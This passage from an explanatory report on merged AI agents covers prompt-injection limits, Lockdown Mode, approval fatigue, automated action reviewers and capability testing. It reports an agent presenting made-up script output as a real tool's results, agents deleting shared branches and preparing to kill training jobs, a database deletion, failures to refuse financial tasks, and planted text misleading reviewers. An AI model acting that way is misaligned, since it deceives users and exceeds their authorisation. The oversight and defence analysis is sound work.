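AI companies have mostly used simpler limits. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it turned off memory so that attackers couldn't use planted instructions to steal anything from earlier conversations. As a result, a user who had once told ChatGPT they couldn't manage stairs would have to mention it again.

The terminal could only fetch images and certain datasets from the internet, such as commonly used government ones. This restriction made it hard for an attacker to send files out through the terminal. It did not affect the visual browser, which could still fill in a form on an attacker's site, or the connectors that read the user's email.

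The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) record no change to either limit. The product is no longer available, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs people to ChatGPT Work, which seems to have dropped the terminal restriction. *ChatGPT Work*, a guide from Chico State, a California university, describes the new product as running code with internet access and keeping files between sessions. Those files can hold both private data and planted text, so they bring back some of the risk OpenAI had avoided by turning off memory.

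### Site limits in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a different approach, which Google took with the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. For each task, the agent has one list of websites it can only read and another of websites where it can also click and type. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This check isn't given any text from web pages, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly.

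Chrome also hides from the agent any part of a page, such as an advertisement, that comes from an unlisted site. This would help against the fake cookie banner if the banner came from an advertiser's site. To stop leaks through web addresses, Chrome lets the agent open an address the model has written only if that address is already known and public.

With these limits, instructions planted in a hotel review should not be able to send the agent to the user's bank. The limits help much less when the review is on the same site as the booking form. The agent has to read and type there, so the planted text could still lead it to pick a more expensive room. If the task also needs the user's webmail, the agent is allowed on both sites and can carry data from one to the other.

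The address check may also have a gap. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool spelled out a name by following one link per letter, and an attacker could make all those pages public. The attacker's site would still have to pass the relevance check, which would be easier if it looked like a hotel website.

The main drawback for users is that the agent may not follow a useful link to an unexpected site, or may not see a map or payment form that another company provides. Google expected to have to adjust this balance. According to Parker, its first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

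### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest limit is Lockdown Mode, which blocks most routes by which stolen data could leave. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts four months later, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In this mode, ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Deep research, agent mode and file downloads are off, and ChatGPT may not show images from the web.

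This would stop the attack on the Lisbon trip when the agent tries to open the attacker's address. But it would also keep the agent from booking anything. The agent could still describe Lisbon's hotels from saved pages, though the prices might be out of date.

Lockdown Mode has gaps besides the wrong answers that planted text can still cause. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the mode does not affect memory, and users can turn it off for a single chat. In organisation-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. It also does not affect Codex's network access. Because Codex is now in the same desktop app, someone who turns on Lockdown Mode and then switches to Codex may have less protection than they expect.

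### Administrators' controls

Organisations that use ChatGPT Work can set narrower limits than Lockdown Mode. Their administrators can control which plugins employees can use, how the browser works and whether cloud tasks have network access. On the desktop, Work builds on the controls for Codex. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an administrator can block every website except those on an approved list, and separately allow or forbid uploads and downloads on each one. Administrators can set similar rules for desktop applications, and employees can't override any of these settings.

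Administrators can let a plugin read but not write, so that the agent can search a mailbox but not send from it. They can also block actions that a plugin gains later, since an update could otherwise give the agent a new way to send data out. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, most new plugins start switched off, while ChatGPT Business starts with apps on, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

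A list of approved sites defends well against leaks to unknown sites, but it doesn't help much when the planted text arrives in an email or a shared document and the data leaves through an approved service. The list also seriously hinders open-ended research. An employee who wants to compare small hotels in Lisbon would need someone to approve every hotel's site first.

The controls over content are fairly coarse. An administrator can block the agent from a whole shared drive on Google Drive but not from a single folder. For Outlook, the agent can skip emails with a confidentiality label, but this setting doesn't check attachments for labels.

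A more basic problem is that these rules apply to sites, apps and actions one at a time, whereas the Rule of Two concerns combinations. An administrator may have good reasons to let employees read email, browse the web and submit forms, but this also allows one agent to do all three in the same task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

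Rules can also fail to cover a new part of a merged product. Chico State's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings* lists network access as disabled for code in canvas, ChatGPT's editor for writing and programming. The same university describes Work as running code with internet access. The university may have chosen both deliberately, but an administrator who had only disabled network access for canvas could easily think the setting also applied to Work.

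### Whether barriers bring the separate products back

If the harness has to keep web research away from the inbox, and the inbox away from the booking form, there may be little left of the merged agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely agree with this objection. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and they recommend building agents for specific applications.

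Lockdown Mode supports them. With it on, ChatGPT loses the abilities that OpenAI had merged into it and is again mostly a chatbot.

The other designs keep more of the system merged. Of the four levels at which products can merge, the phased trip separates the tool set and part of the harness, but it keeps one interface and needs only one model. Software carries the hotel's name and price from research to booking, so the user doesn't have to. CaMeL separates even less, because a single program can use the browser, the terminal and the calendar within one task, though CaMeL restricts which information can pass between them.

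These barriers can also make the agent safer than the old products, since Operator had the whole trifecta whenever the user was logged in. In the phased trip, only the booking phase combines A, B and C, and the user has to approve the agent's actions in that phase.

I think the objection is right about flexibility, though. A merged agent is useful partly because it can change its plans after reading something. A program written in advance can make only the changes its planner allowed for, such as trying a second hotel if the first is full. It can't decide to stay in Sintra because a page mentions a football final in Lisbon, unless the planner anticipated that too.

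The difficulty is greatest when the untrusted text contains the steps of the task, as a hotel's check-in email does. The planner can't include those steps without reading the email, so the user has to either let the agent follow untrusted instructions or check in by hand.

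## Approvals and automated monitors

A barrier can stop an agent from reaching the user's bank, but it can't ensure that the agent books the room the user wanted, so the action itself has to be checked. In 2025, users did most of this checking. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had assigned much of it to other models.

### Confirmations, takeover and Watch Mode

ChatGPT agent paused for the user's confirmation before it finalised any action that affected the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. The user could review what it had done, then correct it, redirect it or let it continue. The user could also take over the browser, and had to do so to type a password.

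Sensitive websites had an extra control called Watch Mode, which OpenAI had already used in Operator. If the agent's visual browser was logged in to an email or bank account, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode then stayed on for the rest of the task. For example, if the agent opened the user's webmail to find an old booking, the user would have to stay active in the conversation while the agent went on to compare hotels.

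Stopping the agent whenever nobody is watching is safe, but it removes much of the reason to have one. OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the rule. The agent's successor, ChatGPT Work, runs Scheduled Tasks while the user is away from their computer and phone, which this rule would prevent.

OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation, and how often it refused financial tasks that it was not supposed to do at all:

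| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Asked before changing permissions, such as access to a shared document | 100.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
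| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

The merged agent asked for approval on 91% of the actions that required it, about as reliably as Operator. If each request is independent, the chance that the agent fails to ask at least once during a task with ten such actions is $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or about 61%.

OpenAI warns that 91.0% is an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. If the true rate were 97%, the chance of at least one missed confirmation request in ten actions would be about 26%. The results for critical actions also suggest that most of the missed requests were for minor actions. A miss could still be expensive, since Operator once made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation.

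ChatGPT agent did worse on refusals. It failed to refuse 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for the newer Operator. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, and the two agents used different models, so merging the capabilities may not have caused the difference. Confirmations don't make up for these failures, because a user who asked for a transfer will presumably approve it when the agent checks.

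### Approval fatigue

A confirmation protects the user only if they read it. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examines every request it gets, approves about 99% of them. A controlled experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

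The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a product to promote as a replacement for these prompts. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program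 it can write in Python.

Anthropic also studied millions of interactions in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes as a detailed and nuanced picture of how people use permissions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they don't simply approve everything. A plan lets the user make one decision about the whole job, in terms they can judge. A travel assistant would probably get more careful answers if it asked once about a £600 non-refundable booking than if it asked before opening every page.

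### Models as reviewers

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands, by default without internet access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, its request goes to a separate agent instead of the user. That agent approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

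Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had 720 interruptions instead of three. OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it. ChatGPT Work launched with a version of Auto-review that checks important actions involving connected tools.

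Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode in Claude Code, where reading files and editing them within the project need no review. Most other actions go to a fast filter that outputs only yes or no. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about whether to block it.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. When it merged Cowork and chat in September, Claude still asked the user before each action by default. About six weeks later, in late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. Claude Code users can still switch to manual approval.

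The two companies let their reviewers see different things. The table combines the account of auto mode in Anthropic's engineering article with OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to its reviewer:

| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | The relevant ones | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Results from tools | The relevant ones | No |
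| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Main things it blocks | Sending private data to untrusted places, hunting for passwords, weakening security, running untrusted code, irreversible damage | Much the same, plus skipping safeguards on shared systems |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also hides tool results, to keep out any instructions planted in them. As a result, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent is about to email the user's passport number to a hotel, the reviewer can see the email address but not whether it came from the hotel's own site. When Anthropic tried showing the reviewer more, the reviewer got worse at catching actions the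 user had not authorised.

OpenAI's reviewer can look at the evidence and sometimes runs its own read-only checks. This should help with the passport example, but it also lets planted text reach the reviewer. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Computer use is awkward for both designs. Codex still asks the user directly before it operates a new application through the screen. If a reviewer like Anthropic's received tool calls without screenshots, it would have the same trouble judging clicks as CaMeL's policies do.

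### Misses and false alarms

Published miss rates for automated reviewers range from under 1% to 81%, depending on the test:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Invented cases of planted instructions that steal data or run an attacker's code | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
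| Auto mode | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Auto mode | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| The 1,053 testers | The same commands | 86% |
| Auto mode | 128 ambiguous requests about running live software | 81% |

Auto mode did far better than the human testers in the direct comparison. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring a tired human's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

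These commands were clearly dangerous, though. Reviewers find it harder to judge an overeager agent, which tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent began deleting the copies on the shared server, when the user may only have meant the ones on their own machine.

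The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases of this kind, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

The 81% comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports a test of deliberately ambiguous requests, so it is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. But the test exposed a structural gap, because the agent made many of the risky changes by editing files in its project, which auto mode allows without review. Auto-review has a similar limit, since it checks only actions that leave the sandbox.

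A stricter reviewer would miss fewer dangerous actions but block more harmless ones. Anthropic's fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If ten in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full system would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so most of its denials would be mistakes. A denial therefore doesn't end the task. The agent tries another approach, and in OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable one more than half of the time.

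Anthropic's data on real sessions also favours auto mode. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less convincing because another model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may already be doing riskier work.

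Outside testing has improved auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic responded to the first results, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. In November 2026, OpenAI let Apollo, METR and two other groups begin assessing its safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A reviewer that does well in such tests may still miss an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

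### Always-on agents

When ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025, the user started every task. Isa Fulford told Sequoia Capital that future agents should also do things without being asked. OpenAI launched dots, its main attempt at this so far, on 29 September 2026.

Each dot works in a browser on a separate cloud computer, and plugins link it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). The user gives it goals, and it keeps looking for ways to help after they close the chat. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

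The research in this example needs no approval because it changes nothing. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that a dot can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this proactive research is read-only. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set Custom Rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts.

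The read-only limit is sensible because it stops an unattended agent from buying or deleting anything. It is less effective at protecting privacy, because a read-only agent can still leak data, as ShadowLeak showed. If a dot reads a false claim overnight, that claim could also shape what it proposes in the morning, and the user may know nothing about the page that influenced the proposal.

In December, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan and let them sign in to websites with saved passwords. It also added an activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect background work (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address so that users can forward messages to it. If the address also accepted messages from strangers, they could send text straight to an agent that is always running.

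Ortiz had been sceptical of proactive agents, but what her dot noticed without being asked amazed her. That is one reporter's experience, and it concerns usefulness more than safety. Anthropic's records of Claude Code better show what can go wrong when an agent works for a long time. In one long session inside the company, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a shared computing system. It had also prepared deletions that would have stopped AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode blocked the commands before they ran, whereas a person checking an activity view an hour later would have been too late to stop them.

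### One record and one place to intervene

A merged agent should be easier to supervise than several separate products in some ways, because all its steps can go into one record and the user has only one agent to stop. In the attack on the Lisbon trip, for example, the order of the steps reveals the theft, and only a joint record would show that order.

OpenAI gives organisations some of this visibility. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to see their workspace agents' activity in one console, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. A company's own oversight software can also access ChatGPT Work's conversations and actions. OpenAI adds a way to identify the persistent agents it runs internally, which should help investigators tell an agent's actions from an employee's.

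But someone has to read the record, and at ten seconds per action, a person would need almost 28 hours to check 10,000 actions. An automated reviewer can keep up, but it may be given only part of the record, as Anthropic's is by design. The record also helps less once the agent has acted, because an administrator may be able to trace a leaked file but not recover it.

Sub-agents complicate this further because they receive the coordinator's instruction in place of the user's message, so a task that the user never wanted can look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks each task when the coordinator hands it over. It also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, the coordinator gets the results with a warning attached.

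Merging also broadens what each approval allows. A user who tells Operator to stop asking lets it act in a browser without approval. In a merged assistant, the same choice may also cover email, files and a terminal, and an always-on agent can keep using that permission after the user has forgotten about it.

Evidence from Claude Code suggests that people copying results between the old products wouldn't have been checking them very carefully by the fiftieth time. A model is a better choice for that kind of checking, but a poor substitute for the user when the decision depends on something the user hasn't said. A model can check that the agent is booking a hotel in Lisbon, as the user asked, but if the user hasn't mentioned that they may have to cancel, the check won't account for it.

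## Dangerous capabilities and the case for keeping systems narrow

Approvals and automated reviewers protect users from an agent's mistakes, but a user who wants to cause harm will approve every step. AI companies therefore test whether a new model could help someone do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Combining tools in one agent makes these tests harder to design, because a model may be far more capable with a browser and a terminal than without them.

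The results also matter to an older debate about whether to build general agents. Some researchers argue that a collection of narrow systems could do the same work more safely.

### Testing with and without tools

A test without tools can understate what a product can do. A model on its own can only describe how to break into a network, but with a terminal it can try a command, read the error message and try something else. Even a test with tools may miss some capabilities that a better harness or more time could reveal. OpenAI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound.

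Web access can cause the opposite error. If the answers to a test are online, an agent may find them without being able to solve the problems. Its score is then roughly

$$s = r + (1 - r)\,\ell$$

where $s$ is the measured score, $r$ is the share of problems it can solve by itself, and $\ell$ is its chance of finding a published answer to one of the others. An agent that can solve 30% of the problems and finds answers to 40% of the rest will score 58%.

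OpenAI calls this contamination, and it has changed at least one result. The company had reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. When it removed more of the contamination, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

Whether looking up an answer counts as cheating depends on the risk being tested. If the concern is that someone will misuse published research, finding the right paper is part of the help the agent provides. But a copied solution doesn't show that a model can discover unknown flaws in software. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on hacking challenges, it focused on results without browsing.

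Testers of a merged product also need it to stay the same during testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was partway through testing ChatGPT agent when the agent apparently stopped making long chains of searches and calculations. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on SecureBio's tests fell below o3's.

### ChatGPT agent's "High" classification

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

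Most of the tests used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | Even GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models | Below the median expert, at 42% |
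| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Between 63% and 80% | A strong PhD-level expert scored 63%, and experts' consensus answers 80% |
| Hard questions that need a thorough literature search, 10 questions | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

The last result is the most relevant to merging these capabilities. SecureBio found that the agent was roughly as good as o3 overall but better at tasks that required finding and combining several sources. The agent could also handle several parts of a complicated request in one conversation, which SecureBio thought gave a malicious user a clearer path to harm.

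Ten questions is a small sample, however. If o3's true success rate on them was 15%, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made it easier for any other model to look better.

The agent was less impressive at operating specialist software. It could not install one biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. Seven outside experts rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but its work with tools was weaker. They also found errors that could delay someone with some experience by months.

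OpenAI tested the effect on novices more directly. It gave people two one-hour quizzes about making either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines for one quiz and had ChatGPT agent for the other:

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

This is reasonable evidence against a large benefit, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large one, of 0.6 standard deviations. The participants also used an early version of the product, presumably with safeguards that may have blocked information the agent could otherwise have given. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months OpenAI expects a real attempt to take, and the experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

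Given these gaps, the precaution seems justified. The tests didn't establish that the agent was dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out, and underestimating the danger would have been much worse than overestimating it.

### The safeguards that followed

The classification required OpenAI to add safeguards before launch. The company trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast filter checked every conversation for biology-related content and passed any it found to a reasoning model that could block the answer. These checks covered the agent's tool calls as well as the user's messages and the final output, because an agent can do harm before it writes an answer.

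On difficult requests written by biologists, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time. The fast filter caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a separate, deliberately hard test. If failures at each stage were independent, about 2.4% of such difficult requests would get through. Someone who tried fifty of them would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one through.

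That rough calculation shows why OpenAI also watched for people who kept asking. It scanned conversations for users trying to create a biological threat, banned their accounts, and could report extreme cases to the police. It planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers, since the filters would block some legitimate work.

Outside testers still found weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found seven attacks that each worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, found three ways to get past some of the defences but no way to get past all of them. FAR.AI warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

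### Hacking ability in general-purpose models

ChatGPT agent was weak at hacking. OpenAI tested it on a simulated network like that of a small online shop, and it failed to break in even with hints. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code. Its results were similar to o3's, so merging the tools had added little to its hacking ability.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI's general-purpose models could break into a much better defended network. The UK institute built one called Zero Energy, which AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Each model had to find and exploit a route by itself. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

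| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had turned off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not mean that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

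Even with only twelve runs, a perfect record is strong evidence of ability. It suggests a true success rate above about 78% under these conditions. The models could not look up the answer, because the institute had spent five months building a new network and had not planned a solution. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

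OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking, and the institute agreed that its results support this rating. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion.

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra also used working systems instead of written questions. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI also had to update a test of exploiting software flaws because the model scored 100%. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may simply be harder,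 but the gap is a reason to distrust a perfect score on an old test.

OpenAI's testing now covers how agents behave as well as what they can do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks to help check whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its permissions. OpenAI also found that the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

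OpenAI's models aren't the only ones with this ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete an easier network attack designed by the institute, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute believes the gains were not limited to one family of models.

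AI models gained hacking ability without anyone having to build a specialist hacking system, which matters for the debate about narrow systems. Finding a flaw in a network takes much the same skills as repairing software, so a company that improves a model at one may well improve it at the other. Selling the model only as a coding assistant or a research tool would limit which tools and requests could bring out the ability, but wouldn't remove it.

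### Drexler's bounded services

The most detailed case for narrow systems is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. At the time, people discussing advanced AI often assumed that it would be a single agent that improved itself and pursued its own goals in the world. Drexler called this the classic model of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and argued that nobody needed such an agent.

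People value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. No single service needs every ability; software that drives a car, for example, doesn't have to prove theorems. But people do need a general ability to produce new services when they want them. Drexler proposed that AI could automate producing new services too, until the services together covered every task, and he called this Comprehensive AI Services.

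He expected this arrangement to be safer because developers could test each component separately and limit its knowledge, memory and computing use. They could also have independent systems criticise one another's work. A single agent that did everything internally would give developers fewer places to check or restrict it.

Drexler thought services could help criminals, or interact in ways that produced the behaviour of a dangerous agent. He also thought they would make it easier to build AGI, which he considered unnecessary but expected someone to build unless others actively prevented it.

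The mergers of 2025 and 2026 only partly contradict Drexler's account. He expected one service to coordinate the others and give users a seamless interface to them, which is consistent with a single text box. But he also thought developers would build broad systems by combining specialised components, whereas ChatGPT agent used one model for everything. When Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches, one model did about as well on average as five specialists, so companies had less reason to keep the components separate than Drexler had supposed.

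Drexler's claims about safety hold up better. The defences against prompt injection with the strongest guarantees separate a planner from a reader, and OpenAI's Auto-review separates the agent that acts from the one that approves. But these components are often general models in restricted roles. They lack the limits on knowledge that he had in mind, and two copies of one model may share blind spots.

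The mergers provide almost no evidence about his central target, a self-improving agent with goals of its own. Today's merged agents don't rewrite themselves as they work, and they mostly pursue tasks that users give them, so whether a self-improving agent with its own goals would be worth its risks is still an open question. But always-on agents such as dots weaken one of the limits he relied on, because they keep working after a task ends.

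### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, puts the danger in a particular combination of properties. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in March 2025, argues that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence and should build something else instead. In an interview with TWiT, a technology podcast network, he described the three properties that AI companies were trying to combine:

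- **Intelligence:** the system matches or exceeds human performance.
- **Generality:** it can do this in many fields.
- **Autonomy:** it can pursue goals independently.

Only humans currently have all three, in his view. He contrasts such systems with "tool AIs", which act only when someone asks them to. A system can be excellent in one or two of these respects and still be a tool. Software that predicts protein shapes, for example, may be better than any human at that job without being general or autonomous.

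Merging search, computer use and code made the products more general, auto mode and dots made them more autonomous, and newer models made them more intelligent. Companies could have stopped at any of these steps. For example, a merged assistant that asks before every action is general but not very autonomous, and Claude worked this way by default for about six weeks after its September merger.

But narrowness is not enough to make a system safe. The Replit assistant that deleted a database was a coding specialist, and deep research leaked private data even though it could only read. Zero Energy tested autonomy and intelligence in one field, and a specialist with the same hacking skills would be just as dangerous to a company's network. Each of these harms required only part of Aguirre's combination.

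This does not refute him, because he worries mainly about systems that people could not control and that would replace them, and no merged product has yet tested that. Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met its standard for an employee, so they seem to fall short of his first property in at least some ordinary office work. The mergers also don't show whether tools would give people most of what they want from AGI. People abandoned ChatGPT agent and adopted Claude Code in large numbers, which is some evidence of demand for narrower products, though Claude Code often acts without waiting for permission.

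### Gwern on tools and agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people may not stick with tools even if tools are safer. A tool, in his sense, works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent also takes the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route, and a self-driving car is an agent because it follows one.

Gwern's first argument is economic. As the machine gets faster, the person approving its work becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human approval. A machine ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15, and approval now takes two thirds of that time. No further improvement in the machine can bring the total below 10 minutes. He expects competition to push the person out, especially since people who only check a machine's choices lose the skill to judge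 them.

His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to read, which data to learn from and how long to think will give better answers than one that can't. He also offers a simple proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always decline to act and behave like one.

The economic argument has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic now let automated reviewers handle most of the approvals that users once gave. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so the human check that tool advocates rely on was already weak. Because it was also slow, companies removed it without needing a crisis.

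Deep research supports the second argument, since a system that chooses its next search can answer questions that a fixed set of results can't. The proof is less reliable in practice because, as Gwern acknowledges, it assumes that an agent has learned when acting won't help. Extra options can hurt a model that chooses badly among them. ChatGPT agent gave more wrong answers to short factual questions than o3 with browsing, and one small Qwen model did worse when Fan and colleagues gave it extra tools.

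Gwern's essay is about agency, however, while the mergers were mostly about generality. Operator could already act in 2025, but in a narrow domain. The essay better explains why companies give agents more freedom than why they combine them, so someone could accept its whole argument and still prefer ten narrow agents to one general one.

### Ngo on combining narrow systems

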